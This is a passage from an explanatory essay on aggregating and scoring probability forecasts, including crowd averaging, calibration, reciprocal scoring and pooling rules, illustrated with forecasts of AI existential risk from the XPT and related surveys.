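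The optimist's forecast of 10% and the pessimist's of 50% are each 20 percentage points from their average of 30%, so the spread, measured as the mean squared distance from the average, is 0.04. If a disaster doesn't happen, the optimist's squared error is 0.01 and the pessimist's is 0.25, for a mean of 0.13, while the average forecast's squared error is 0.09. If it does happen, the two squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, for a mean of 0.53, while the average forecast's is 0.49. In both cases, the average forecast's squared error is lower than the mean of the two by 0.04, which equals the spread. A forecaster's Brier score is the mean of these squared errors over many possible disasters.

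| How often disasters happen | Optimist (10%) | Pessimist (50%) | Mean of their two scores | Average forecast (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The biases cancel only in the middle row, where the average forecast scores better than both forecasters. In the top row it scores much worse than the optimist, and in the bottom row it scores worse than the pessimist. In every row, though, its score is 0.04 better than the mean of the two forecasters' scores.

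*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the squared error of a crowd's average estimate can still be large, even though it is never greater than the members' mean squared error.

### Estimates on both sides of the truth

Larrick and Soll introduced the term "bracketing" in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* for two estimates that fall on different sides of the truth. If a jar holds 100 coins and two people guess 80 and 110, their errors are 20 and 10, but their average of 95 is off by only 5. If they guess 110 and 120, their average is off by 15, the mean of their two errors. So if we measure error by distance from the truth, averaging beats the typical person only when the estimates bracket the truth. If we measure squared error, averaging also helps when they don't, because large misses count for more.

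Soll demonstrates the effect by asking students how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a 1.5-liter bottle. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, reports that their guesses range from \$20 to \$2,000 but average \$70, and the answer is \$69. Larrick and Soll found in several experiments that people often believed an average would be no more accurate than the typical judge, though fewer made this mistake when they could easily see that the guesses fell on both sides of the truth.

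Probability estimates are harder to check than guesses about coins. A single yes-or-no event has an outcome of 0 or 1, so any two probabilities between those values fall on the same side of the outcome. We can say that 10% and 50% bracket the truth only if we know how often such events happen, and nobody knows that for AI extinction.

When two forecasts bracket the true frequency, their average is more accurate than both only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller one. The same condition applies to averaging a person's first and second guesses. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the average of 30% beats both only when the true frequency is between 20% and 40%, the middle half of the range between them.

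The same arithmetic applies to the concerned participants and skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whatever their temperaments. Their median estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%, which average to about 10%. That average is closer to the right figure than either median only if the right figure is between roughly 5% and 15%. If it is 1%, the skeptics' median is off by less than one percentage point and the average is off by about nine.

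### When a less accurate member helps more

In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgments has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of one randomly chosen member. The random choice can be weighted toward more skilled members, so this can be a harder test than beating the typical member. They conclude that a weighted average is almost always better than relying on the best member, even if the members are biased, unless you can identify the best member with certainty.

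The table shows why. When disasters happen 5% of the time, anyone who knew this would listen only to the optimist. But someone who had to guess which forecaster was better would need more than a 70% chance of guessing right to expect a better score than the average's 0.11. When disasters happen 60% of the time, the pessimist is the better choice, and they would need more than a two-thirds chance of guessing right. In the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to beliefs about long-range risk, so the XPT gives no reason to be that confident in either side. This is a good reason to average as a hedge, but it doesn't make the average accurate. Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalyzed a sports-betting experiment in which people's predictions were systematically biased, and found that the crowd was not particularly accurate but still beat individuals.

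They also found that a crowd gains most over its members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible. Suppose two people's errors vary from question to question with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Averaging two estimates halves the variance if their errors are unrelated and does nothing if their errors are identical. If one estimate is always too high by as much as the other is too low, averaging removes the variance completely. Davis-Stober and colleagues compare combining estimates with opposing errors to buying an asset that does well when others do badly.

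A panel can therefore gain more from a less accurate person whose errors differ from the other members' than from a more accurate person whose errors are similar. Suppose disasters happen 30% of the time and the optimist always says 10%. Someone who always says 15% is slightly more accurate than the pessimist, who always says 50%. But averaging the optimist with that person gives 12.5%, while averaging the optimist with the pessimist gives 30%.

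More disagreement isn't always better. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes the social scientist Scott Page for arguing that large diversity implies a small error. Moving one person's estimate changes that person's error as well as the spread, so the terms of the identity aren't independent. If the pessimist goes from 50% to 90% in the same example, the spread quadruples to 0.16, but the average rises to 50% and its Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. The paper gives a case in which diversity more than triples and the crowd's squared error becomes more than 40 times larger. Similarly, *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error* warns that adding people who are less able than the existing members can do more harm than their different views do good.

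### Shared bias, individual bias and noise

To see what a balanced panel can fix, it helps to divide each forecast into four parts. Let $q_j$ be the right probability for question $j$. Forecaster $i$ then says

$$p_{ij} = q_j + B + b_i + n_{ij}.$$

$B$ is the shared bias, by which everyone tends to be too high or too low. $b_i$ is the individual bias, by which forecaster $i$ differs from the others on every question. $n_{ij}$ is noise, which changes unpredictably from one forecast to the next. If the noise is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance between the average forecast and the right probability is

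$$(B + \bar{b})^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the members' average individual bias. Adding members reduces the second term, and balancing the panel can bring $\bar{b}$ to zero. Neither changes $B$.

In every row of the first table, the optimist has an individual bias of −20 points and the pessimist has one of +20, so these biases cancel in the average. The rows differ only in the shared bias, which is +25 points when disasters happen 5% of the time, zero at 30%, and −30 points at 60%.

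Real forecasts also contain noise. Suppose that on questions whose right probability is 50%, a shared bias raises everyone's forecasts by 5 points, optimism lowers some forecasts by a further 20 points from that level, pessimism raises others by 20, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points. The typical miss here is the square root of the expected squared distance between a forecast and the right probability.

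| Panel | Typical miss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 optimist | 25 |
| 10 optimists | 16 |
| 1,000 optimists | 15 |
| 1 optimist and 1 pessimist | 15 |
| 5 optimists and 5 pessimists | 8 |
| 500 optimists and 500 pessimists | 5 |

In this example, averaging an optimist's estimate with one pessimist's improves it as much as averaging it with those of 999 more optimists. But even the largest balanced panel is still off by the 5 points that everyone shares. Similarly, adding superforecasters to a panel of experts couldn't correct the underestimate of AI progress that both groups shared.

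*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model for estimating how large each of these errors is in geopolitical forecasts. In the paper's example, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. Someone with no information should say 25%. Someone who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so their forecasts vary because they have partial information. Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, so their forecast is biased. Someone who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first will also switch between 50% and 0%, but this variation is pure noise.

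The researchers applied the model to forecasts from a US intelligence tournament held from 2011 to 2015, in which thousands of people estimated the chances of events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for European Union membership. For forecasts made a month before the outcome was known, removing noise would have cut a typical group's Brier score by about half, and removing bias would have cut it by about a quarter. Lack of information accounted for the rest.

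Most groups shared a bias toward expecting change. The model's estimates imply that untrained people working alone gave an average forecast of about 38% for changes that happened about 19% of the time. Superforecasters had relatively little of this bias. Working in teams reduced it for other people, perhaps because the organizers had told team members to question each other's views.

The model assumes that everyone in a group has the same expected bias, so it doesn't measure individual bias separately. If some members consistently gave higher probabilities than others, much of that difference would probably count as noise. So stable differences between people, such as optimism, could still matter, even though the result shows that a group can have a substantial bias that balancing its members against each other wouldn't remove.

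*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) later applied the model to averages. It found that averaging untrained individuals' probabilities reduced noise, which improved their Brier score by about 0.07. Averaging also added bias and lost information, which worsened the score by 0.02, so the net improvement was 0.05. Increasing the crowd from 5 to 75 people reduced noise a little more but did not remove the average's bias toward 50%.

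That bias arises because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right figure is 1%, an estimate can be at most one point too low but up to 99 points too high, so random errors tend to raise the average.

Optimists can't easily balance pessimists on rare events, because probabilities can't go below 0%. If the right probability of an AI catastrophe is 5%, a pessimist who says 25% is 20 points too high, but an optimist can be at most 5 points too low. Four optimists would all have to say 0% to bring the average back to 5%. Averaging the estimates of equal numbers of optimists and pessimists can therefore give a result that is much too high, though other ways of combining estimates treat small probabilities differently.

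### An unbiased average can still be uncalibrated

When disasters happen 30% of the time, the average of 10% and 50% is both unbiased and calibrated, but only because these two forecasters never change their answers. People who respond to evidence give different probabilities to different events, and averaging their forecasts introduces miscalibration even if each person is perfectly calibrated.

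Suppose half of all events of some kind happen. Two people each get an independent clue about every event, and each clue is right 80% of the time. Each person says 80% when their clue is positive and 20% when it is negative, so both are calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is also 80%. But each positive clue multiplies the odds by four, so the two together raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%.

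| What the two people say | How often this occurs | Average forecast | Share of events that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

The average has no overall bias, since its mean forecast is 50% and half the events happen. It also has a better Brier score than either person, 0.131 against 0.16. But it is underconfident, and someone who combined the clues correctly would score 0.118.

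This holds beyond the example. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) also cites Hora's 2004 proof of a similar result for forecasts of quantities.

For an equal average of two people, the proof needs only the identity from earlier. Write $E$ for the average over many questions. If the first person is calibrated, the events they give 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value, so $E[p_1y] = E[p_1^2]$. The same is true of the second person. Therefore

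$$E[\bar{p}y] = \tfrac{1}{2}E[p_1^2] + \tfrac{1}{2}E[p_2^2] = E[\bar{p}^2] + \tfrac{1}{4}E[(p_1-p_2)^2].$$

The average is calibrated only if $E[\bar{p}y] = E[\bar{p}^2]$. That requires the last term, the spread, to be zero, which means the two people always give the same forecast. So the disagreement that improves the average's score also makes it uncalibrated.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, warns that seeking out diverse forecasters can help when they predict a single number but hurt when they give probabilities. Forecasts of when something will happen have the same problem. Averaging two calibrated forecasts of this kind gives a range of times that is too wide (*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, 2025).

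The theorem applies only if the forecasters are calibrated, and most people aren't. Suppose the two people overreact to their clues and say 94% or 6% instead of 80% or 20%. Each is overconfident, because events they put at 94% happen only 80% of the time. But when they agree, the event they favor has a 94% chance, and when they disagree, their average is 50%, which is also right. Their average is calibrated only because each happened to overreact by exactly the right amount.

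How underconfident an average is also depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If two forecasters both say 80% because they saw the same clue, the right answer is still 80%. People who have spent months debating AI risk have read many of the same arguments, so agreement among them should raise confidence much less than agreement among people with independent evidence. Correcting an average for underconfidence, which forecasters call extremizing, could easily make the average less accurate if the contributors share more evidence than the correction assumes.

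### Do mixed crowds do better in practice?

In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, Stephanie de Oliveira Chen and Richard Nisbett examined when a small, socially diverse crowd makes more accurate estimates than a homogeneous one. For diversity to help, people's social identity must predict their judgments, that effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average estimates must fall on both sides of the truth. These conditions were rarely met in seven survey studies.

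The University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018) describes research in which participants predicted things like football scores, votes for presidential candidates and book ratings. The researchers then averaged the answers in groups of eight. Diverse groups were sometimes more accurate, but usually by a small margin, because people from the same social group often disagreed enough to provide most of the benefit of averaging.

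Mixing ways of thinking has worked better. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, asked 152 people to date 40 historical events. They told some to follow their intuition and gave them seven seconds per question, and told others to think carefully for as long as they liked. Crowds of 48 intuitive participants missed by an average of 82 years, crowds of 48 careful participants missed by 88, and crowds with 24 of each missed by 52. The two groups made different mistakes. The correlation between the errors of an intuitive and a careful participant was −0.03, compared with 0.07 between two intuitive participants and 0.18 between two careful ones.

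The advantage was much smaller in crowds of two, where mixed pairs missed by 141 years, intuitive pairs by 159 and careful pairs by 150. This makes sense because a small crowd's average still contains a lot of noise, while most of the remaining error in a large crowd comes from mistakes its members share.

Keck and Tang's second experiment is closer to forecasting AI risk because it asked for probabilities. Ninety-eight people estimated the chances of a win for each team and of a draw in 48 matches at the 2018 soccer World Cup. Keck and Tang added up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so their Brier scores run from 0 (perfect) to 2. Large mixed crowds scored 0.69, better than the 0.75 for crowds of only intuitive or only careful forecasters. But someone who knew nothing about soccer and gave each outcome a one-in-three chance would have scored 0.67, slightly better than the mixed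 crowds.

Using data on twins, Barneron, Yaniv and colleagues (2024) found in *Genetically-diverse crowds are wiser* that genetically diverse groups made more accurate collective judgments than genetically similar ones. Genes could affect judgment in many ways, though, so this is little evidence that a mix of optimists and pessimists would do better.

None of these studies sorted people by optimism, but a rough calculation shows how much balancing temperaments might matter. Suppose half of all forecasters are optimists and half are pessimists, and that temperament has a correlation of 0.15 with their estimates, the same size as the weak link between optimism and perceived danger in Hilton and colleagues' survey of students. If there is no shared bias, a panel of eight people with the same temperament would have an expected squared error about 18% higher than a balanced panel of eight. With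 100 people on each panel, it would be more than three times as high, because averaging would have removed most of the other differences between people. But if everyone also shared a bias half as large as the standard deviation of individual errors, the expected squared error of the 100-person panel with one temperament would be only about 9% higher than that of the balanced one.

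## How can an estimate be scored when its outcome will not be known in time?

A prize for being right about the year 2100 gives people little reason to think hard today. At 5% interest, $100 payable 78 years from now is worth about $2. If the question is about human extinction, the prize is also worthless if extinction occurs, because nobody will be left to collect it.

This second problem encourages dishonesty as well as laziness. Suppose someone believes the probability of extinction is $q$, states $p$, and will earn 1 minus their squared error. The Brier score normally rewards honesty, but if extinction cancels the payment, they expect to earn

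$$(1-q)(1-p^2),$$

which is highest when $p$ is zero, whatever they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 20% expects 0.77 for saying so and 0.80 for saying 0%. And since humanity can go extinct only once, even a prize that somehow avoided both problems would mostly reward luck.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) concludes that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. It proposes also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments, which organizers can check within weeks.

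### Paying people to predict each other

The main method for scoring such estimates is reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get, so forecasts can be scored before the outcome is known.

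Rewarding people for giving matching answers can encourage them to look for the truth. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize if all three answers match. Matching on 0 wins the same prize as matching on 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

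Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which forecasters care partly about the truth and partly about the prize. Let $t$ be a forecaster's own best estimate and $m$ what they expect the others to say. If $\alpha$ and $\pi$ are the weights they put on truth and on the prize, their best answer is

$$f = \frac{\alpha t + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

When everyone has unbiased evidence and no reason to think that other people's evidence points to a different estimate, $m$ equals $t$ and the honest answer is best. But if a concerned forecaster believes the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, their best answer is 1.9%.

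The paper responds that forecasters with strong records are seldom badly biased, so others won't gain by betting that they are. This is reasonable for questions about elections or oil prices but much weaker for AI risk, where people with strong records disagree several-fold and members of each camp already think the other camp is wrong. The XPT's organizers asked forecasters separately for their own beliefs, which removed the reason to distort them, but the organizers then had no way to reward the accuracy of those beliefs.

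### Does it work when the answer is known?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve within the month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and the stock market. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the winners were drawn at random.

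The reciprocal-scoring and Brier-scoring groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate. Both were more accurate than the people whose prizes depended on luck. On a second measure, which used the whole range of outcomes that people thought possible, the reciprocal-scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier-scoring group, and the difference was statistically significant. The two groups also put in similar effort, typically spending 44 minutes under reciprocal scoring and 41 under Brier scoring.

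The experiment shows, encouragingly, that people work about as hard to match a good panel as to match reality. But it didn't test two groups predicting each other, because the 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what actually happened, while everyone else was trying to match their answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes this as closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate stands in for the truth, than to reciprocal scoring. For AI extinction, nobody can supply a panel that has itself been scored against reality.

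In a second study, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. Nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt, so this study shows how to use the method but not how accurate it is.

### How it can reward a shared mistake

Reciprocal scoring measures agreement, so it can't detect an error that both groups make. In the XPT, for example, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and superforecasters gave it 2.3%, but AI did win gold by then. The table compares two imaginary participants under both kinds of scoring, using the experts' 8.6% as the target for the reciprocal score. Lower scores are better in both columns.

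| Forecast | Squared distance from the experts' figure | Squared distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Reciprocal scoring would have paid the first participant and punished the second, who was right.

The method also discourages people from using evidence that the other team may not have. Karger and colleagues think large teams solve this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But people who follow the same researchers and read the same blogs don't search independently. And even when an argument is widely available, nearly everyone who reads it may dismiss it.

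Mixing skeptics and concerned people helps only a little. A group containing both is less likely to share a blind spot, but each member still scores best by predicting the median, so someone with an unusual and correct view has no reason to state it.

### People who predicted others well gave lower estimates

In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried about catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares the median estimates for 2100 from the best-scoring fifth of each group with those from the group as a whole.

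| | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best-scoring superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Best-scoring AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

Among the AI experts, the five best at predicting others' estimates put the risk of extinction at less than a tenth of what the whole group did, though five people is a very small sample. If skill at predicting others is a sign of good judgment, this is a point in the skeptics' favor. Hadshar cites evidence that the skill goes with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether it also goes with accuracy on long-range ones.

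Another, more mundane possibility is that superforecasters simply knew what the others would say. They are a fairly small social group whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. They scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Familiarity can't explain why the same pattern appeared among the experts, though.

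The scoring itself could produce the pattern if people overestimate how much others agree with them. Suppose the true median estimate is 2%, and everyone guesses that it lies halfway between 2% and their own estimate. A skeptic who believes 0.1% will guess 1.05% and miss by about one percentage point. A concerned person who believes 30% will guess 16% and miss by 14. Both make the same mistake, but the concerned person scores far worse when error is measured in percentage points, because a guess that is too low can miss by at most two points. The best scorers will then mostly be people with low estimates, whatever the actual risk is. This explanation fits the finding by Karger and colleagues, in their journal article on the XPT, that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts.

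The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, which counts against the idea that better judgment explains the low estimates. So although participants who predicted others' estimates well tended to give low ones themselves, this is only weak evidence for the skeptics. It is good evidence that the most concerned participants didn't know how unusual their views were.

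### When a panel's later opinion settles the question

Another way to score vague questions is to resolve them by people's later opinions. The XPT, for example, asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and a 2023 crux was whether named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. In 2025, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened.

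The average expert predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the votes. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after two readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability.

The distinction matters more than it might seem to. Let $r$ be someone's probability of rapid progress, and suppose they expect 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid and 20% to choose it anyway if it isn't. The share they should expect is

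$$0.85\,r + 0.20\,(1-r).$$

Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should answer 35%, so someone who answers 23% must think the chance is only about 5%. If they had more faith in the panel, an answer of 23% could mean they think the chance is 23%. If they expected only 60% of panelists to recognize rapid progress, and none to report it when it hadn't happened, the same answer would mean they think the chance is 38%.

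The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Under squared error, people should give the average share they expect, as above. Under absolute error, they should give the median of the shares they think possible, weighted by likelihood. For the person who answered 35%, that median is only 20%, because they think slower progress is more likely. Few people work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

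The institute had sensible reasons for asking the question this way. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, and a count of votes gives researchers something to score. It also separates a stubborn person's own opinion from their view of what their peers will conclude. But researchers can't tell from one number both how fast someone expects AI to advance and how far they trust the panel. Asking for a plain probability as well would fix this, and organizers of a panel on AI risk should do the same for any question that the panel's members will settle. Even then, if the members share a bias, their votes will confirm their own forecasts.

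### The wording of the question

Scoring also assumes that people have a definite probability in mind, but for very unlikely events they may not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites the XPT's public survey as an extreme cautionary example. People in that survey estimated the probability of AI extinction to be nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they were given examples of rare events. The median for extinction from any cause also fell, from 5% to one in 15 million.

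Besides adding examples, the second version of the survey asked people to fill in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage, and nobody knows which change mattered more. The examples may have lowered the answers, but asking for a percentage may also raise them, since people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99. So there is no obvious reason to treat either version as neutral.

The AI researchers' answers also depended on wording, though far less. Some were asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and their median was 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Part of the gap comes from people's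 preference for round numbers, which makes medians jump. The averages were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, but the second was still higher.

Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which suggests that examples of rare events wouldn't lower their estimates as much as the public's.

The usual scoring rules do little to make people careful with such small probabilities. If extinction doesn't happen, someone who said 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and someone who said one in 30 million gets almost exactly 0. Reciprocal scoring based on squared distance has the same weakness. When the other team's median is 0.38%, a person who answers 0.0001% loses only 0.000014, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 3,800. A logarithmic score separates small estimates better, but only if the event happens or the organizers score people on ratios instead of percentage points.

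### How well do forecasts hold up over decades?

Few researchers have been able to score forecasts over more than a few years. In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published an analysis of forecasts made up to 25 years ahead about slow-moving changes, such as which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, so expertise can help decades ahead, but we can't assume it will help on a new subject. These events also had many past examples, and 25 years is less than a third of the period that the XPT's forecasts for 2100 cover.

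According to Big Think, it will take 10 to 20 years before the XPT can begin to show whether forecasters' short-range accuracy correlates with their long-range accuracy.

Some critics think governments should decide how to use these estimates without waiting for better evidence, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues against using them. The wording effects support that argument for any single estimate. But governments still have to choose, and a government that ignores the risk is acting as if it were very small.

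### Could an AI forecaster be the referee?

An AI system has no career in AI safety or reputation as a skeptic to defend. If it also forecast better than people, both camps might accept it as a judge. According to Alexander, AI forecasters equaled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions by November 2026. The best were specialized systems from forecasting startups, and general-purpose models were about six months behind.

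They are also cheap enough to use for almost any question. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an earlier post on Alexander's blog, one system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A second system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The outcome will not be known for years.

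Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison with humans in ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the test compares new AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters who made those forecasts worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams, which do better. Good Judgment also thinks that many of the questions are too easy to answer from databases, and that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

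The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but most of these objections are fair. The one about old human forecasts doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems compete on the same questions at the same time. Humans finished first and second in the spring 2026 contest, and an AI finished third. By November, Alexander was citing the Cup as another place where AI had caught up.

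Copying matters more for AI risk than for most subjects. A system that relies on market prices will do well wherever a good market exists, but there is no useful market in human extinction, for the same reasons that forecasts of it are hard to score. The closest substitute for a market price is what people have already written about the risk.

AI forecasters are also weaker at conditional questions, meaning questions about how likely one thing is if another happens. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander's post, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. A referee would need to be good at conditional questions, because every crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration depended on one.

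Policy questions are harder still because they ask about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates, which governments are most likely to impose when many people are dying. A forecaster could therefore correctly expect more deaths if there is a mandate, while believing that mandates save lives. Strict AI laws might also be correlated with a higher risk of catastrophe because governments pass them after a frightening accident. To study how well AI systems distinguish correlation from causation, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

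AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as have the best human forecasters. Using an AI forecaster to judge the estimates of optimists and pessimists can't correct this error if it is also the main error in both groups' estimates.

### What language models say about AI risk

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI researchers' survey question about future AI advances (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers.

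The models have learned from much of the same text, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so their agreement should not be treated as a consensus among 241 forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect an average of what people have written, along with choices that developers made in training. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams of such models would predict each other very well and earn high scores, even if the writing they learned from was badly wrong.

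More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, but more expensive models gave higher ones, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price roughly tracks ability, so greater ability might explain the higher estimates, but so might differences in how developers train the models. These were general-purpose models answering a single prompt without web access, and a specialized forecasting system might do better.

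People might not accept a referee's verdict anyway. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by monitoring data centers. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. The post, which supports the idea, concluded that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. That may well be true, but a skeptic or a concerned person could say the same about any estimate of extinction risk they didn't like.

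Kauk suggests testing whether models trained without published risk estimates still give similar answers. A large change would confirm that the models had mostly been repeating those estimates. If the answers stayed similar, the models could still have absorbed their view of the danger from other writing about AI.

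## How should the estimates of two opposed groups be combined?

The dispute over AI risk is unresolved, so a panel that wants a single number has to calculate it from its members' estimates, and the choice of formula can change the result more than debate does. Over eight weeks of discussion in 2023, the concerned group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell by 5 percentage points, to 20%. Two standard ways of combining that figure with the skeptics' 0.12% differ by more than 8 points. The mean of the probabilities is 10.1%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. The same arithmetic would apply to a panel of optimists and pessimists.

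### Three ways to average

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by the number of people. For the two medians it is 10.1%.

The median is the middle estimate, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number. With only two estimates it equals the mean, so it is useful only when a panel has each person's estimate.

For the geometric mean of odds, convert each probability $p$ to odds, $o = p/(1-p)$, multiply the odds of all $N$ people together, take the $N$th root and convert back. Here that gives

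$$\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.0012} \approx 0.0173,$$

or a probability of about 1.7%. This is slightly more than the 1.5% that comes from multiplying the probabilities themselves. Using odds ensures that the combined chances of catastrophe and of no catastrophe add up to 100%. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains, the method is the same as taking an ordinary mean of the logarithms of the odds. It therefore counts the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 9%.

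### What each method assumes

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula depends on where the estimates came from. The mean is right when only one of the estimates applies and nobody knows which. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the combined estimate is 55%.

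For AI risk, this means assuming that one camp is right and that each has an even chance of being the one. Someone who gives the concerned group a probability $w$ of being right should estimate the risk as

$$w \times 20\% + (1-w) \times 0.12\%.$$

This formula gives 1.7% only if $w$ is about 8%. So anyone who thinks one camp or the other is right and reports the geometric mean is siding heavily with the skeptics.

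The geometric mean is harder to justify from first principles. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exactly right if two people start at 50%, see independent evidence, and then report log odds twice as large as their evidence supports. For these two groups, that would mean that everyone started out thinking a catastrophe was as likely as not, and that the skeptics' evidence justified 3.4% and the concerned group's 33%. I doubt many people in either group would say this describes them.

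A looser argument is that someone who says 0.12% instead of 1% is claiming to know something, and the mean almost ignores the difference. If the skeptics' median were 1%, the mean would rise only from 10.1% to 10.5%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Rosenberg and colleagues used the latter to merge two participants' estimates of how likely a crux was, arguing that probabilities are "more multiplicative than additive".

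The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* replies that a very low estimate isn't always based on strong evidence, and that one unreliable person can move the geometric mean as far as they like. This problem arose in the 2023 study, where two skeptics gave final estimates of one in a million. One had first entered a figure at least ten times too low by mistake. The other had been "endlessly arguing" with themselves over the number of zeros, and finally multiplied their estimate by ten "with frankly very little in the way of logic". That change raised the geometric mean of all 22 forecasts by 11% of its value and had no noticeable effect on the arithmetic mean.

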